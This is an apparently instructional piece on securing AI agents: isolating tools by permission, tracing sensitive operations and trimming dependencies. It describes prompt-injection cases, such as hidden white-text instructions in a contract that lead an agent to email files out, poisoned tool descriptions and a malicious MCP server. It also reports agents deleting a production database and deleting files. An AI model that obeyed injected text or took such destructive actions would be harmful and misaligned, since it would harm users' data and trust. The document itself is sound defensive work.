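# Isolating high-risk agent tools and narrowing their dependencies

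## Why an agent's tools should not all run in one process

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function, such as reading a PDF, fetching a web page or sending an email. The program that runs the loop and calls these functions is the harness. Most tools rely on software libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries normally run with every permission the agent's own process has. A permission is a right to use a resource, such as a directory, a network address, or a password or token, or to start other programs. Isolating a tool means running it apart from the rest with only the permissions it needs. Narrowing its dependencies means removing the libraries it includes but doesn't use.

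A hypothetical document assistant has four tools. Its user wants it to read supplier contracts in a folder, add up the amounts, look up an exchange rate and email the total to a colleague.

| Tool | Permissions it needs |
|---|---|
| PDF extractor | Read files |
| Code runner | Start programs, write to a workspace |
| Web fetcher | Network |
| Mail sender | Network, mail token |

No tool in the table needs everything. If all four run in one process, every library behind every one of them gets everything anyway.

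### What happens when the model calls a tool

The model only produces text, and it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure as an algorithm. The harness starts a list of messages with its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It sends the list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the list back to the model. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches its step limit.

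In the document assistant, the model might call a tool to get the text of one contract. The harness runs the PDF extractor, which calls a parsing library, which may call other libraries for fonts, images or decompression. Library code on the user's machine has then processed a stranger's file, and the extracted text is in the message list that the model will use to choose its next step.

### What code in one process shares

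A process is a running program with its own memory. The operating system checks permissions for the process as a whole and does not distinguish which library inside it made a request. If a PDF parser and a mail sender run in the same process, the parser can read the same memory, open the same files and use the same network connection as the mail sender. It can also read the same environment variables, which are named settings a program receives when it starts. Developers often keep passwords and tokens there. If the mail token is among them, a hostile PDF library can read it with about one line of code.

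According to the official security guide for Node.js, a JavaScript runtime, any package can access the network and the file system, so it can send any data anywhere. In the guide's example, an attacker takes over the account of a popular logging library's maintainer and ships a small update that sends the environment variables to a remote server as soon as the logger starts. The application's developer may never have chosen that logger, since it could be a transitive dependency, a package that a tool gets only because another of its packages needs it.

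Python and Node.js do not isolate modules from one another, and their developers are open about this. Modules organise code but do not hold permissions. According to *Python Security*, an online guide, an attacker who can execute arbitrary Python code basically gets full access to the system, and any separation has to come from outside Python. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, a design document for the language, wrote that people had tried many times to build a sandbox inside the standard Python interpreter and had failed every time. He explained that the sandbox has to forbid functions that Python itself needs. For example, it should obviously forbid turning text into runnable code, but Python does this whenever it imports a module from source. If the function is left in for imports, hostile code finds some indirect way to reach it.

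Neither of the two Node.js features that look like boundaries is designed to contain malicious code. One module runs code in a separate context, but Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns against using it for untrusted code. The permission system can deny a process access to files, the network or child processes. Node.js' *Permissions* compares it to a seat belt, because it stops trusted code from doing damage by accident but malicious code can bypass it. This follows from the project's threat model, which treats all code Node.js is asked to run as trusted, including every package from the npm registry.

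Running a tool in a separate process only partly isolates it. Many tools now reach agents through MCP servers, programs that offer one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. These servers often run as separate processes, but *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that they typically start as local sub-processes of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. They have their own memory but share the agent's files, network and user account. Separate memory alone offers little protection. According to the Node.js documentation, for example, a Node process running under the permission system with no grants can still force another Node process of the same user to open its debugging interface. The documentation recommends running the two under different operating-system users or using isolation mechanisms outside Node.

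Pirch and colleagues ran sixteen attacks against four open-source agents that run on the user's own machine and accept third-party "skills", which are packaged instructions that can bundle their own programs. All sixteen succeeded against OpenClaw, the best known of the four, which uses no sandbox by default. Two of these attacks, one reading secrets from environment variables and the other from credential stores, failed against the other three agents, which had sandboxes of some kind. The scoring favored the attacker, since one success in up to three tries was enough, and the researchers mostly used recommended default settings.

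NemoClaw puts the entire agent inside one sandbox, which protected the host's configuration and credentials. A malicious skill could still read another skill's private log and write into the agent's memory, because a sandbox around the whole agent does not protect its tools from one another.

### Three routes to harm

Harm can come from text that misleads the model, from bad code in a library, or from a mistake by the agent. Isolation helps with all three, but to very different degrees.

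In a **prompt injection**, the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads. This works because the message list mixes instructions with data, and Pirch and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably tell them apart. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic failure between an agent and its tools as the agent treating what a tool returns as a trusted instruction.

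Suppose one of the contracts contains an instruction, in white type, to forward the whole folder to an outside address. The PDF extractor returns that line with the rest of the text, and the model reads it and calls the mail sender. Both tools work correctly, and no code exceeds its permissions. A boundary between the extractor and the mail sender would not stop this, because the instruction reaches the model through the message list. Bühler and colleagues concede more generally that access control cannot prevent an attack that stays within what the policy allows.

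In a variant called the "puppet attack", the hostile text sits in a tool's description. A poisoned description from one MCP server can make the agent send a harmless web fetcher on another server to a different address. The fetcher's code is clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack.

Isolation can limit the harm a misled model does, though it doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. If the code runner has no network access, an attacker who injects text cannot use it to upload files. If the mail sender can deliver only to company addresses, an instruction hidden in white text in a contract can do much less harm.

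**Flawed and malicious libraries** are the threats that isolation helps with most. A flawed library contains an unintended bug, and an attacker needs input that triggers it, such as a malformed PDF. Developers call such a flaw reachable when input to the tool can cause the flawed function to run. A malicious library needs no special input, because the hostile code is already in place. Bühler and colleagues reproduce an example from a server that claims to offer Google Maps. Its function for looking up a place starts with Google's address, then builds a different one from lists of character codes and sends the request there. The tool's description gives no sign of this, and a hurried reader of the code could easily miss it.

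A compartment is a set of code that runs together with one set of permissions, separated from the rest. If the PDF extractor runs in a compartment with read access to the contracts folder and no network access, a compromised parser can still read the contracts, but it has no connection to send them over and no mail token to steal. However, the extractor has to return text to the model, so a compromised parser can write a prompt injection into that text to try to get the contracts sent out through the mail sender. It is therefore a mistake to treat library compromise and prompt injection as separate problems with separate owners.

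Some libraries also need the dangerous permission for their ordinary work. Any code that uses a token to access the mail service can misuse that token, however well the code is isolated.

An agent can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that deleted a live production database during a code freeze. The agent had access to the database, and empty inputs had confused it. The paper also lists file deletions by Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and presents both cases as failures of isolation. That explanation is only partly convincing, because a boundary would have prevented the database loss only if the agent didn't need write access to production. If its job required that access, no boundary could have blocked the wrong deletion while allowing legitimate ones.

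Isolating a tool can limit the damage it does. If the code runner works on copies in its workspace, a mistaken delete command destroys only the copies. To prevent the damage that isolation doesn't, a person or a program has to check the action before it takes effect. Jing and colleagues treat the point between the agent's decision and its execution as a separate boundary, where a system can still check, delay or block an unsafe step.

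### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Splitting a program by permission is a much older idea than agents. The best-known example is OpenSSH, free software for logging in to remote computers. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) explains that, before the split, the process that handled each connection needed superuser rights throughout, because it had to create terminals and prove the server's identity with a private key. The same process also parsed whatever arrived from the network, so one exploitable bug anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

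"Preventing Privilege Escalation" describes an OpenSSH server split into two processes. A small monitor process keeps the superuser rights, and a larger child process handles all network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused user identity and can access only an empty directory. To perform a privileged operation, it must send a request to the monitor, which has a short list of the requests valid at that stage and shuts down if it receives any other. The child never receives the private key, so it sends the monitor a value to sign and gets back the signature.

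After the split, about two thirds of OpenSSH's source lines, third-party libraries included, ran without special privilege, and one third kept it. Provos and colleagues inferred that about two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra rights. This assumes that bugs are spread evenly over the code, and they themselves called it a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Their review of several serious holes in OpenSSH is better evidence, because in each case the split would have kept the attacker from gaining superuser rights. One of the holes was in zlib, an external compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own source could not have found it. Likewise, an agent developer who audits only the agent's own code will not find flaws in an external PDF parser.

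*Preventing Privilege Escalation* acknowledges that an attacker who controls the child process can still open local network connections, use up the machine's resources or send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug. These limits did not hurt adoption, and OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

OpenSSH's design carries over to agents only in part. OpenSSH only had to separate superuser rights from everything else, while the document assistant has several permissions that are dangerous mainly in combination. The login protocol also has a fixed order, so the monitor can always check whether a request is valid at that step. An agent's tool calls have no fixed order for the harness to check against. If the agent reads a contract and then sends an email, it may be doing what the user asked or following the instruction in the contract's line of white text.

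### Putting a boundary around code, and removing code

A boundary stops code in a compartment from using anything it was not granted. This limits the damage when the code goes wrong, whereas removing code leaves less that can go wrong. In OpenSSH, for example, splitting the program into separate processes removed no code and added about three thousand lines, some seven percent of the existing source. The flawed zlib code was still there, and an attacker could still have used it to take over the child process. Turning compression off would have made the flaw unusable, but OpenSSH would have lost the feature.

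Making a program small does not isolate it either. Nanobot, another of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, has a core loop of fewer than six thousand lines, yet seven of the sixteen attacks succeeded even with its sandbox switched on. Pirch and colleagues warn that moving functions out of a core into separate tools only relocates the complexity, without improving security, unless the moved parts end up with fewer privileges and something controls their interactions with the core.

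The right balance between isolating a tool and reducing its dependencies differs among the document assistant's tools. The PDF extractor needs a parser, and parsers for hostile files will have bugs, so it benefits most from a tight isolation boundary. The mail sender benefits most from having as little code as possible that uses its token, since no boundary can keep the token from code that has to use it.

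## Finding the operations that need isolating

Before isolating an agent's tools, a developer needs an inventory of what those tools can do. The useful things to list are sensitive operations, which are actions in the code that affect something outside the tool, such as starting a program, reading a file or sending a message. One tool often performs several, so the inventory has a row for each operation. Making the inventory takes four steps.

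1. List every tool the model can call. The harness sends the model a description of each one, so its own records are a good place to start.
2. For each tool, write down the sensitive operations that its code and its libraries can perform.
3. For each operation, write down who controls the input. It could be the developer, the user, the model or an outsider.
4. Write down the worst effect the operation could have with the permissions the process has now.

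*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sorts sensitive operations into twelve categories that work well as a checklist: running commands, running generated code, reading files, writing files, deleting files, network access, database access, reading credentials, controlling a browser, sending messages, changing permissions and calling external tools.

The inventory of operations has to come from the code, because a tool's description can leave some out. Anthropic's Git MCP server had a tool for staging files, which means marking them for the next saved version of a project. The tool passed the file names it received to GitPython, a third-party library, and neither checked that the files were inside the project. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker who could influence a file name could stage the user's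 private login key. A second tool, which displays staged changes, would then return the key to the model. An inventory based on the descriptions would have listed "reads files in the project", but the correct entry was "reads any file the user can read". A later release fixed the flaw.

The same study looked for this kind of mismatch in 4,806 MCP servers. In 787 (16.4%), the tools showed signs of file access although the server's category had nothing to do with files. This is only a rough signal, since a language model assigned the labels and many programs have good reasons to write to disk.

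Descriptions can also make tools look riskier than they are. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, had a language model assess 12,230 tools from their descriptions, and it marked 5,666 as potentially risky. When the researchers ran the tools, they confirmed a risky capability in only 1,062. Some of the others may still be dangerous, because the researchers could not confirm the risk of tools that didn't work in the test setup.

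If the model has read a stranger's contract, the stranger may have chosen the tool's argument, so "the model" alone may be an incomplete entry in the column for who controls the input. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies 53 known flaws in MCP servers. In 43 of them, input from outside reached a sensitive operation. Of the 53, 27 are command injection, where a program runs part of its input as a command.

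### Searching the code for known calls

The quickest way to find sensitive operations is to search the source code for the functions that perform them, such as `subprocess.run`, which starts a program in Python. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a toolkit that searches Python code and tool descriptions using a rulebook of keywords and text patterns. It gives each match a weight, adds the weights up to a risk score out of 100, and suggests protections, such as making a directory read-only. On a small test tool that the researchers wrote themselves, the search took under two seconds and found all three capabilities they had put in.

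They also ran it on 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of tool descriptions containing hostile instructions, and it flagged 367 (74.7%). The paper reports a 100% detection rate for samples with explicit signs of a capability, but that figure means little because the rules search for those signs.

Pattern matching flags harmless code that happens to contain a risky keyword, and it misses operations that the code performs indirectly. The Git server's own code, for example, read files by calling GitPython's function for adding them, which doesn't look like a file read. Searching the libraries too would find the read, but it would also return many matches in library code that the tool never runs.

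### Tracing data through the code

Taint analysis is a way to find out whether an attacker can influence a command, which a search for command calls can't show. The analyzer marks the values an outsider could control and follows them through assignments, function calls and return values. If a marked value reaches a sensitive operation, the analyzer reports the path. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), for instance, describes an analyzer that marks the parameters of each MCP tool and looks for paths to functions that run shell commands, make web requests or open files. It also identifies which tool each path belongs to, which an inventory needs.

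Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, compared five analyzers on 32 confirmed flaws in MCP servers.

| Analyzer | Flaws found, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | 1 |
| Semgrep | 8 |
| Snyk Code | 10 |
| MCPScan | 11 |
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 |

CodeQL can also trace data, but it came last because its standard queries don't recognize where an MCP server receives a tool's arguments. MCP-BiFlow, which the researchers built, first identifies the function that handles each tool and starts tracing there. The comparison therefore doesn't show that tracing beats pattern matching. It also includes only vulnerable servers, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

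In a run on 15,452 server repositories, MCP-BiFlow produced 549 groups of warnings, and reviewers rejected 216 in the first pass. In 122 of the rejected groups, the user's input did not control where the request went. The final count was 118 confirmed paths in 87 servers, so anyone using such an analyzer should expect to spend time reading code.

Hou and colleagues also trace data from outside sources into the text a tool returns. In one server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs containers, a tool returned log text that could influence a later tool call. The inventory should therefore include a row for each tool output that may contain text written by outsiders.

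### Watching the tool run

A program must make a system call to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. System calls are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which covers loading machine-learning models, recommends monitoring at this level because all of these actions eventually appear as system calls. An agent's tools also make system calls for these actions, whatever language or library they use.

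The standard Linux program for listing system calls is strace, which *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) describes along with newer methods. One of these, eBPF, runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel and usually slows the tool down less. The monitor in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), also built for machine-learning models, records the address and port of each network connection. These records would expose the fake Google Maps server that assembled its real destination from character codes, provided the hostile function ran during the test.

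For the document assistant, a tester would run each tool alone in a disposable environment, give it ordinary and hostile inputs, and copy the operations from the log into the inventory. The tools must run one at a time because the log shows only which process made each call.

The main weakness of this method is that it records only what the code did during the test. A PDF library may use its font code only for files with embedded fonts, and a malicious library can stay inactive until a certain date. Test inputs also have to be good enough to reach the operation. In six of the 150 vulnerable cases that Huang and colleagues confirmed in their study of file access, the tool accepted the hostile path only inside a valid file, such as a Word document. They planted fake credentials outside the files each tool was supposed to use and checked whether the tool's response contained them. It did in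 136 cases, and the other 14 rested on different evidence, such as something the tool had written. The researchers also warn that the test can miss a violation that never shows up in a response.

mcp-sec-audit has a run-time part that sends hostile inputs to a server in a container and logs its behavior with eBPF. The toolkit's developers tried both parts on nine servers that someone had made vulnerable on purpose.

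| Servers | Flagged by pattern matching | Flagged at run time | Run-time scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 34.2 and 48.5 |
| JavaScript | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 60.7 (five servers), 62.3 and 65.3 |

The JavaScript result is zero because the pattern matcher doesn't support the language yet. The run-time result looks much better, but it is doubtful because five servers with quite different problems got exactly the same score. Two had hidden instructions in their content, one offered malicious tools, one had a name that imitated another server's, and one used outdated packages. An imitated name or an old package doesn't cause any particular system call, so the monitor was probably reacting to something all five servers do, perhaps starting up.

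Huang and colleagues report no tests of mcp-sec-audit on harmless servers, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. A harmless JavaScript server might well score 60.7 too. The log of what each server did is useful for an inventory, but the score is not a reason to isolate one server before another.

### Links that agent frameworks hide

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and connects the model to its tools. This makes the code harder to trace. Ordinary analysis follows function calls, but developers often register a function as a tool by putting a marker above it or adding it to an agent's list of tools. The framework then calls the function when the model selects it, so the developer's program contains no call to follow.

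*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two agents that share a stored conversation. One searches the web and can hand its task to the other, which can send email. Text from a web page could therefore influence an email, although no function in the program connects the search to the email tool. The email tool requires approval before it sends anything, and an inventory should record that too.

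The analyzer AgentFlow has rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks. It uses them to draw a graph of agents, prompts, tools, stored memory and approval steps, and searches the graph for paths from a prompt to the arguments of a sensitive tool. It found such paths in 238 of 5,399 agent programs (4.4%). The most common effect was sending data outside (129 programs), followed by file access (74), database queries (42) and running commands or code (41).

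The researchers checked a sample of 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the operation at the end, such as a calculator that could not run general code. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The causes included tools attached at run time and custom wrappers around commands. Most programs got no report, so the missed risks could add up to a large number.

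AgentFlow does not analyze what happens inside a tool or its libraries. It could show that an agent can reach the Git server's staging tool, but not that GitPython fails to check the path. A full inventory needs both the framework links and the code-level trace.

### The same command in three tools

Not every sensitive operation is dangerous. Cui illustrates this with three tools that contain the same call to run a command, so a search for such calls would flag all three. In the first, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In the second, the code overwrites that input with a fixed value before the call, so an attacker can't affect the command. In the third, the input reaches the command only after a check against a list of allowed values.

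Cui's analyzer, AgentSecGraph, works backwards from each sensitive operation, looking for an input that could influence it and any check along the way. In 67 agent repositories, it found 23,866 sensitive operations. It linked 41.15% of them to an input and found a possible check for 12.88% of them.

The remaining operations may still be unsafe. The analyzer traces data mostly within a small stretch of code, and it is weaker on JavaScript and TypeScript than on Python. It found an input link in under 2% of browser control cases, probably more because of its own limits than because such links are rare. It also found no information about the permissions the operations run with, so the person making the inventory has to get that from the agent's setup.

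Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. The 22 were not a random sample, so the ratio can't be applied to agents in general. It is still a good reason to look for existing protections or limits before treating every powerful operation as an emergency.

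The paper also reports that AgentSecGraph's output kept 91.1% of the relevant facts in nine test cases, while a plain list of operations kept 20%. This comparison is less informative than it looks because each case had five facts, and a plain list could include only one of them, the operation itself.

### Ranking the document assistant's operations

Cui's three tools suggest a simple way to rate attacker control. An operation scores 2 if an outsider's data can reach it unchecked, including through the model. It scores 1 if the code restricts the data first, and 0 if the developer fixes the value.

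Severity ranges from 1 to 3. An operation gets 3 if an attacker could use it to run code of their choice. It gets 2 if private data or a credential could leave the machine, or if the damage would be permanent. It gets 1 if the only effect is on what the model reads. The score is control multiplied by severity.

The table applies this to the document assistant before any isolation, when all four tools run in one process. We assume the web fetcher returns pages as plain text without rendering them.

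| Tool and operation | Who controls the input | Worst effect | Control | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner: start a program | Model, possibly misled by a contract | Runs any command as the user | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| PDF extractor: parse a contract | Supplier | A flaw in the parser lets the supplier run code | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Mail sender: send a message | Model, possibly misled | Contracts go to a stranger | 2 | 2 | 4 |
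| Web fetcher: request an address | Model, possibly misled | Contract text leaves as part of the address | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| PDF extractor: open a file | Model, possibly misled | Model receives a private file from outside the folder | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Web fetcher: return a page | Owner of the website | Model receives hidden instructions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mail sender: read the mail token | Developer | Someone else sends mail as the user | 0 | 2 | 0 |

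The code runner should come first and the PDF extractor second, because an attacker can misuse the code runner with a persuasive sentence, but to take over the extractor they need a reachable flaw and a file that exploits it. The mail sender comes third because it holds a token, and the web fetcher comes last. A fetcher that rendered pages in a browser would need another row with a score of 6, since it would process untrusted data with complicated code, as the PDF extractor does.

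The scores only rank the operations, so a 6 is not three times as bad as a 2. They are still useful for seeing what a change achieves. If the mail sender's code accepted only company addresses, its control rating would fall to 1 and its score to 2.

Rating each row separately underestimates the risk of attacks that use several tools. Zhao and colleagues sorted their 1,062 confirmed tools by whether they take in outside content, read private data or send data out. Only two tools could do all three, and 1,043 could do just one, so an attacker who wants to steal data usually has to combine tools. In the document assistant, hidden instructions on a web page score only 2, but they could make the model open a private file and email it. It helps to note next to each row which of the three the operation does.

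The mail token's score of zero is also misleading. It is zero because nobody outside can influence how the mail sender reads its token, but a malicious library in the same process could still steal the token. The rule works for attacks that arrive through a tool's input, but not for hostile code that is already installed. Any operation that uses a credential should therefore go on the list for isolation, whatever its score.

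## Narrowing a tool's dependency graph

The mail sender's token is at risk from every library that runs in the same process. The number of such libraries depends on the tool's dependency graph, which is all the packages the tool needs, directly or indirectly, and the links between them. A package is a library in the form an installer downloads, usually from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Narrowing the graph takes five steps.

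1. Resolve the full graph, so that the list includes transitive dependencies.
2. Remove the packages the tool doesn't use.
3. Replace a general library with a narrow one if the tool needs only a small part of it.
4. Split any package that serves several tools.
5. Give each tool its own locked environment and its own process.

### Resolving the full graph

Developers usually list only the packages their own code calls. The installer finds everything those packages need, directly or indirectly, and chooses a version of each. The safest way to see the result is to install the tool into an empty directory and check what was installed.

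*PyTrim* (Karakatsanis, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for Python projects. It installs the project in isolation and draws a graph with an arrow from each package to the packages it depends on. In 48 of 971 open-source projects (5%), it found dependencies that ordinary tools had missed because they only read configuration files. The most common cause, in 22 projects, was that the project ran code to work out its list of dependencies. One of them, optimizely-sdk, reads its dependencies from a separate file during installation.

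This method has two drawbacks. PyTrim follows only the default installation options, so it misses packages that come with optional features. Installing a package can also run code from it, so the developer should install it in a disposable environment that contains no passwords or tokens.

Suppose the document assistant's PDF extractor needs 40 packages, the code runner 120, the web fetcher 15 and the mail sender 10. That adds up to 185, but some tools share packages, so only 165 are distinct.

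### Removing packages the tool does not use

Packages often stay on a tool's dependency list after the code has stopped using them. The developers of softlayer-python, for example, replaced the library they used for printing tables and removed every use of the old one from their code. But they left its name in four configuration files, so every new installation still downloaded it.

The simplest detectors compare the packages a project declares with the ones its code imports. PyTrim's default detector also maps which functions call which, so it can catch a package that the code imports but never uses. It found unused packages in 39 of the 971 projects (4%). The researchers checked the changes by hand and proposed them to the maintainers. At the time of writing, the maintainers had accepted 14, closed six because of project policies, and were still reviewing the other 19.

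Four percent is probably too low for agent tools, because the 971 projects were popular and had already been examined in an earlier study of unused packages. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found that unused packages were much more common in ClawHub, the largest public registry of agent skills. They counted 21,012 pairs of a skill and a known flaw in one of its packages.

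| How the skill uses the flawed package | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Declares it but never imports it | 9,239 |
| Uses it only during development | 5,220 |
| Imports it at run time | 5,139 |
| Includes it only in test files | 1,414 |

About three quarters of these combinations would disappear if the skills installed only what they import at run time. But a few authors may account for much of this. The command `pip freeze` lists every Python package installed in an environment, whatever put it there. Five authors had published such lists from an operating system's own Python, which contained 1,158 of the 1,350 exact Python package versions with known flaws. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. If a tool's dependency list came from `pip freeze`, the quickest improvement is to replace it with a list of only the packages the code imports.

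### What breaks when packages go

There is little evidence on how often removal breaks a program. Karakatsanis and colleagues compared PyTrim's edits with 37 earlier clean-ups by developers, and 59 of 60 files matched. But they had told PyTrim which packages to remove, so the comparison tested only whether it edited the files correctly, not whether the packages were safe to remove or the programs still worked.

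The one mismatch was in simple-salesforce. Its developers removed the cryptography package, which their own code didn't use, and changed their requirement for pyjwt to include its optional cryptographic features. PyTrim made only the first change, so a new installation could have lacked the code that pyjwt needs for those features.

Removing a dependency may also break the build if a developer updates some configuration files and forgets others. Karakatsanis and colleagues cite a project where inconsistent files had caused trouble. Removal could also break a program that relies on the start-up code a Python package runs when imported, even if the program never calls the package again, though the researchers found no such case.

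The failures that are hardest to notice involve packages that load only for certain inputs. The document assistant's PDF parser, for example, might use an image library only for scanned contracts. If the developer removes that library, the parser will still work on other contracts. On a scanned one, it might return only the pages it could read and report no error, which would make the total wrong. The developer can check for this by running the extractor before and after the change on a set of files that includes scans and unusual fonts, then comparing the text.

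### Choosing a narrower library

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. It reaches the models of Mistral, a French AI company, by sending web requests with a general web library called httpx instead of using Mistral's own package, `mistralai`. In May 2026, a self-spreading program caused a malicious version of `mistralai` to appear on PyPI. Mistral (2026) reports that it stayed there for about three hours. The hostile code ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the attack explains that LiteLLM never installs or imports `mistralai`, so the code could not run.

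LiteLLM still depends on httpx, which an attacker could also compromise. But it uses httpx for every provider, so its users don't have to trust a separate package for each one.

In the document assistant, the code runner has the most packages that can be cut. Suppose most of its 120 packages belong to a general data-analysis collection that includes code for charts and statistics. The user only wants to add up amounts, so the developer can replace the collection with a small library for reading tables. This reduces the total to 30 packages, but the user can no longer ask for a chart.

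Another option is to write the missing function by hand. This removes a package but adds code that nobody else has tested, and the ClawHub results below suggest that such code is often more dangerous than the package.

### Splitting a package that serves many tools

An MCP server often bundles several tools in one package. If the document assistant's PDF extractor and mail sender were bundled this way, installing the extractor would also install the mail sender's libraries. The server would load both tools into one process, so the parser would again share memory with the mail token.

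To split the package, the developer moves each tool into a package with its own dependency list. Code that both tools need, such as a format for error messages, can go into a third package with no dependencies. The developer then starts each tool as a separate server. The split fails if the extractor's code still imports anything from the mail sender's package, because the extractor will then depend on the mail libraries again.

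The ClawHub study suggests that splitting would be useful in practice. Among 264 skills with confirmed exploitable flaws in their own code, 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code, so one injected command could steal a credential. Splitting would not fix all of these, because a skill that calls a paid service needs its key and a network connection together.

### One locked environment for each tool

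An environment here is a language interpreter and the packages it can import. If all four tools share one environment, each can load all 165 packages. If each has its own, the mail sender can load only its own ten.

A lock file records the exact version of every package in the graph and a hash of its contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package, so the installer can reject any package that differs from the one the developer tested. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the output of `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it records names and versions but no hashes.

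A lock file keeps out new code, but it also preserves old flaws. Li and colleagues found that 49.6% of the skills whose package versions they could determine used at least one package version with a known flaw. When they looked only at exact versions and lock files, the share was 50.7%. In more than three quarters of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Those flaws had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed version almost always existed. Someone therefore has to update the lock file regularly and rerun the tests.

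Lock files also protect only the builds that use them. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, points out that a library that asks for "version 1.0 or later" of a package will bring in the newest compatible version when someone else installs it. Users of an MCP server may therefore install different versions from those in the developer's lock file. Distributing the server as a finished build avoids this.

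Each environment should also run in its own process. The counts below assume a boundary around each process that limits the tool's permissions, because a separate process doesn't limit them by itself.

### Counting packages and permissions

Counting package-permission pairs is a simple way to measure what narrowing achieves. Each pair is one package and one permission its code could use. The document assistant has five permissions: reading files, starting programs, writing to a workspace, using the network and using the mail token. With everything in one process, each of the 165 packages can use all five, which makes 825 pairs.

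After the split, the PDF extractor's packages can only read files and the web fetcher's can only use the network. The code runner's packages have two permissions, and so do the mail sender's. The table also shows what happens if the developer cuts the code runner to 30 packages, assuming no other tool uses the 90 removed packages.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Pairs | Packages that can use the mail token |
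|---|---|---|---|
| One process | 165×5 | 825 | 165 |
| One process, smaller code runner | 75×5 | 375 | 75 |
| Four processes | 40×1 + 120×2 + 15×1 + 10×2 | 315 | 10 |
| Four processes, smaller code runner | 40×1 + 30×2 + 15×1 + 10×2 | 135 | 10 |

Once the mail sender is split off to run alone, only its own ten packages can use the mail token. Cutting the code runner doesn't change that number, but it does remove 180 pairs, all of which involve starting programs or writing to the workspace. A developer with time for only one of the two changes should choose the split.

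The count measures exposure, which is how much code could misuse a permission, not the probability that any code will. Going from 825 pairs to 135 reduces the count by 84%, but this doesn't mean the assistant is 84% safer. The count gives a font library the same weight as a network library, and permission to read one folder the same weight as permission to start any program.

Nobody has the numbers needed to turn exposure into a probability. If each package had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming malicious in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one malicious package would be about 1.6% with 165 packages and 0.7% with 75. The risk varies greatly between real packages because attackers prefer popular ones, and it isn't independent. According to LiteLLM, the May attack that hit `mistralai` produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages.

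### Known flaws that agent input cannot reach

Li and colleagues provide the best test so far of whether narrowing protects agents from flawed libraries. In March 2026, they copied the whole ClawHub registry, which held 48,682 skills. Most declared no dependencies. They could determine package versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of those (the 49.6% mentioned earlier) used a version with a known flaw.

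They then asked whether an attacker could exploit those flaws. They assumed an attacker who controls only content that the agent processes, such as a web page or an email, and cannot change the skill. For each flaw, they recorded which function contained it, what input would trigger it and what other conditions it required. Then they checked by hand whether the agent's input could reach that function. It could in 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). A second researcher independently checked 50 skills and agreed on 49.

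Even among the 47, most cases were minor. Fifteen involved a flaw in requests, a popular web library, that leaks passwords only if the user keeps them in a particular file. Only five involved the kinds of flaws that matter most for an agent, such as running an attacker's code or reading files outside the allowed folder.

The researchers also tried to exploit 40 cases in a sandbox, using harmless payloads and fake credentials.

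| Type of flaw | Cases | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw in a dependency | 14 | 0 |
| Flaw in the skill's own code | 22 | 21 |
| Skill prints a credential | 4 | 3 |

In eight of the 14 dependency cases, the skill didn't import the library, didn't call the flawed function or didn't let the agent's input reach the dangerous argument. The researchers ruled out five more by checking them against the exact function that contained the flaw. Three of those five involved the image library Pillow, which had a flaw in a formula-evaluating function that none of the skills called. The last case involved a flaw that could crash a web server, but exploiting it required a remote client.

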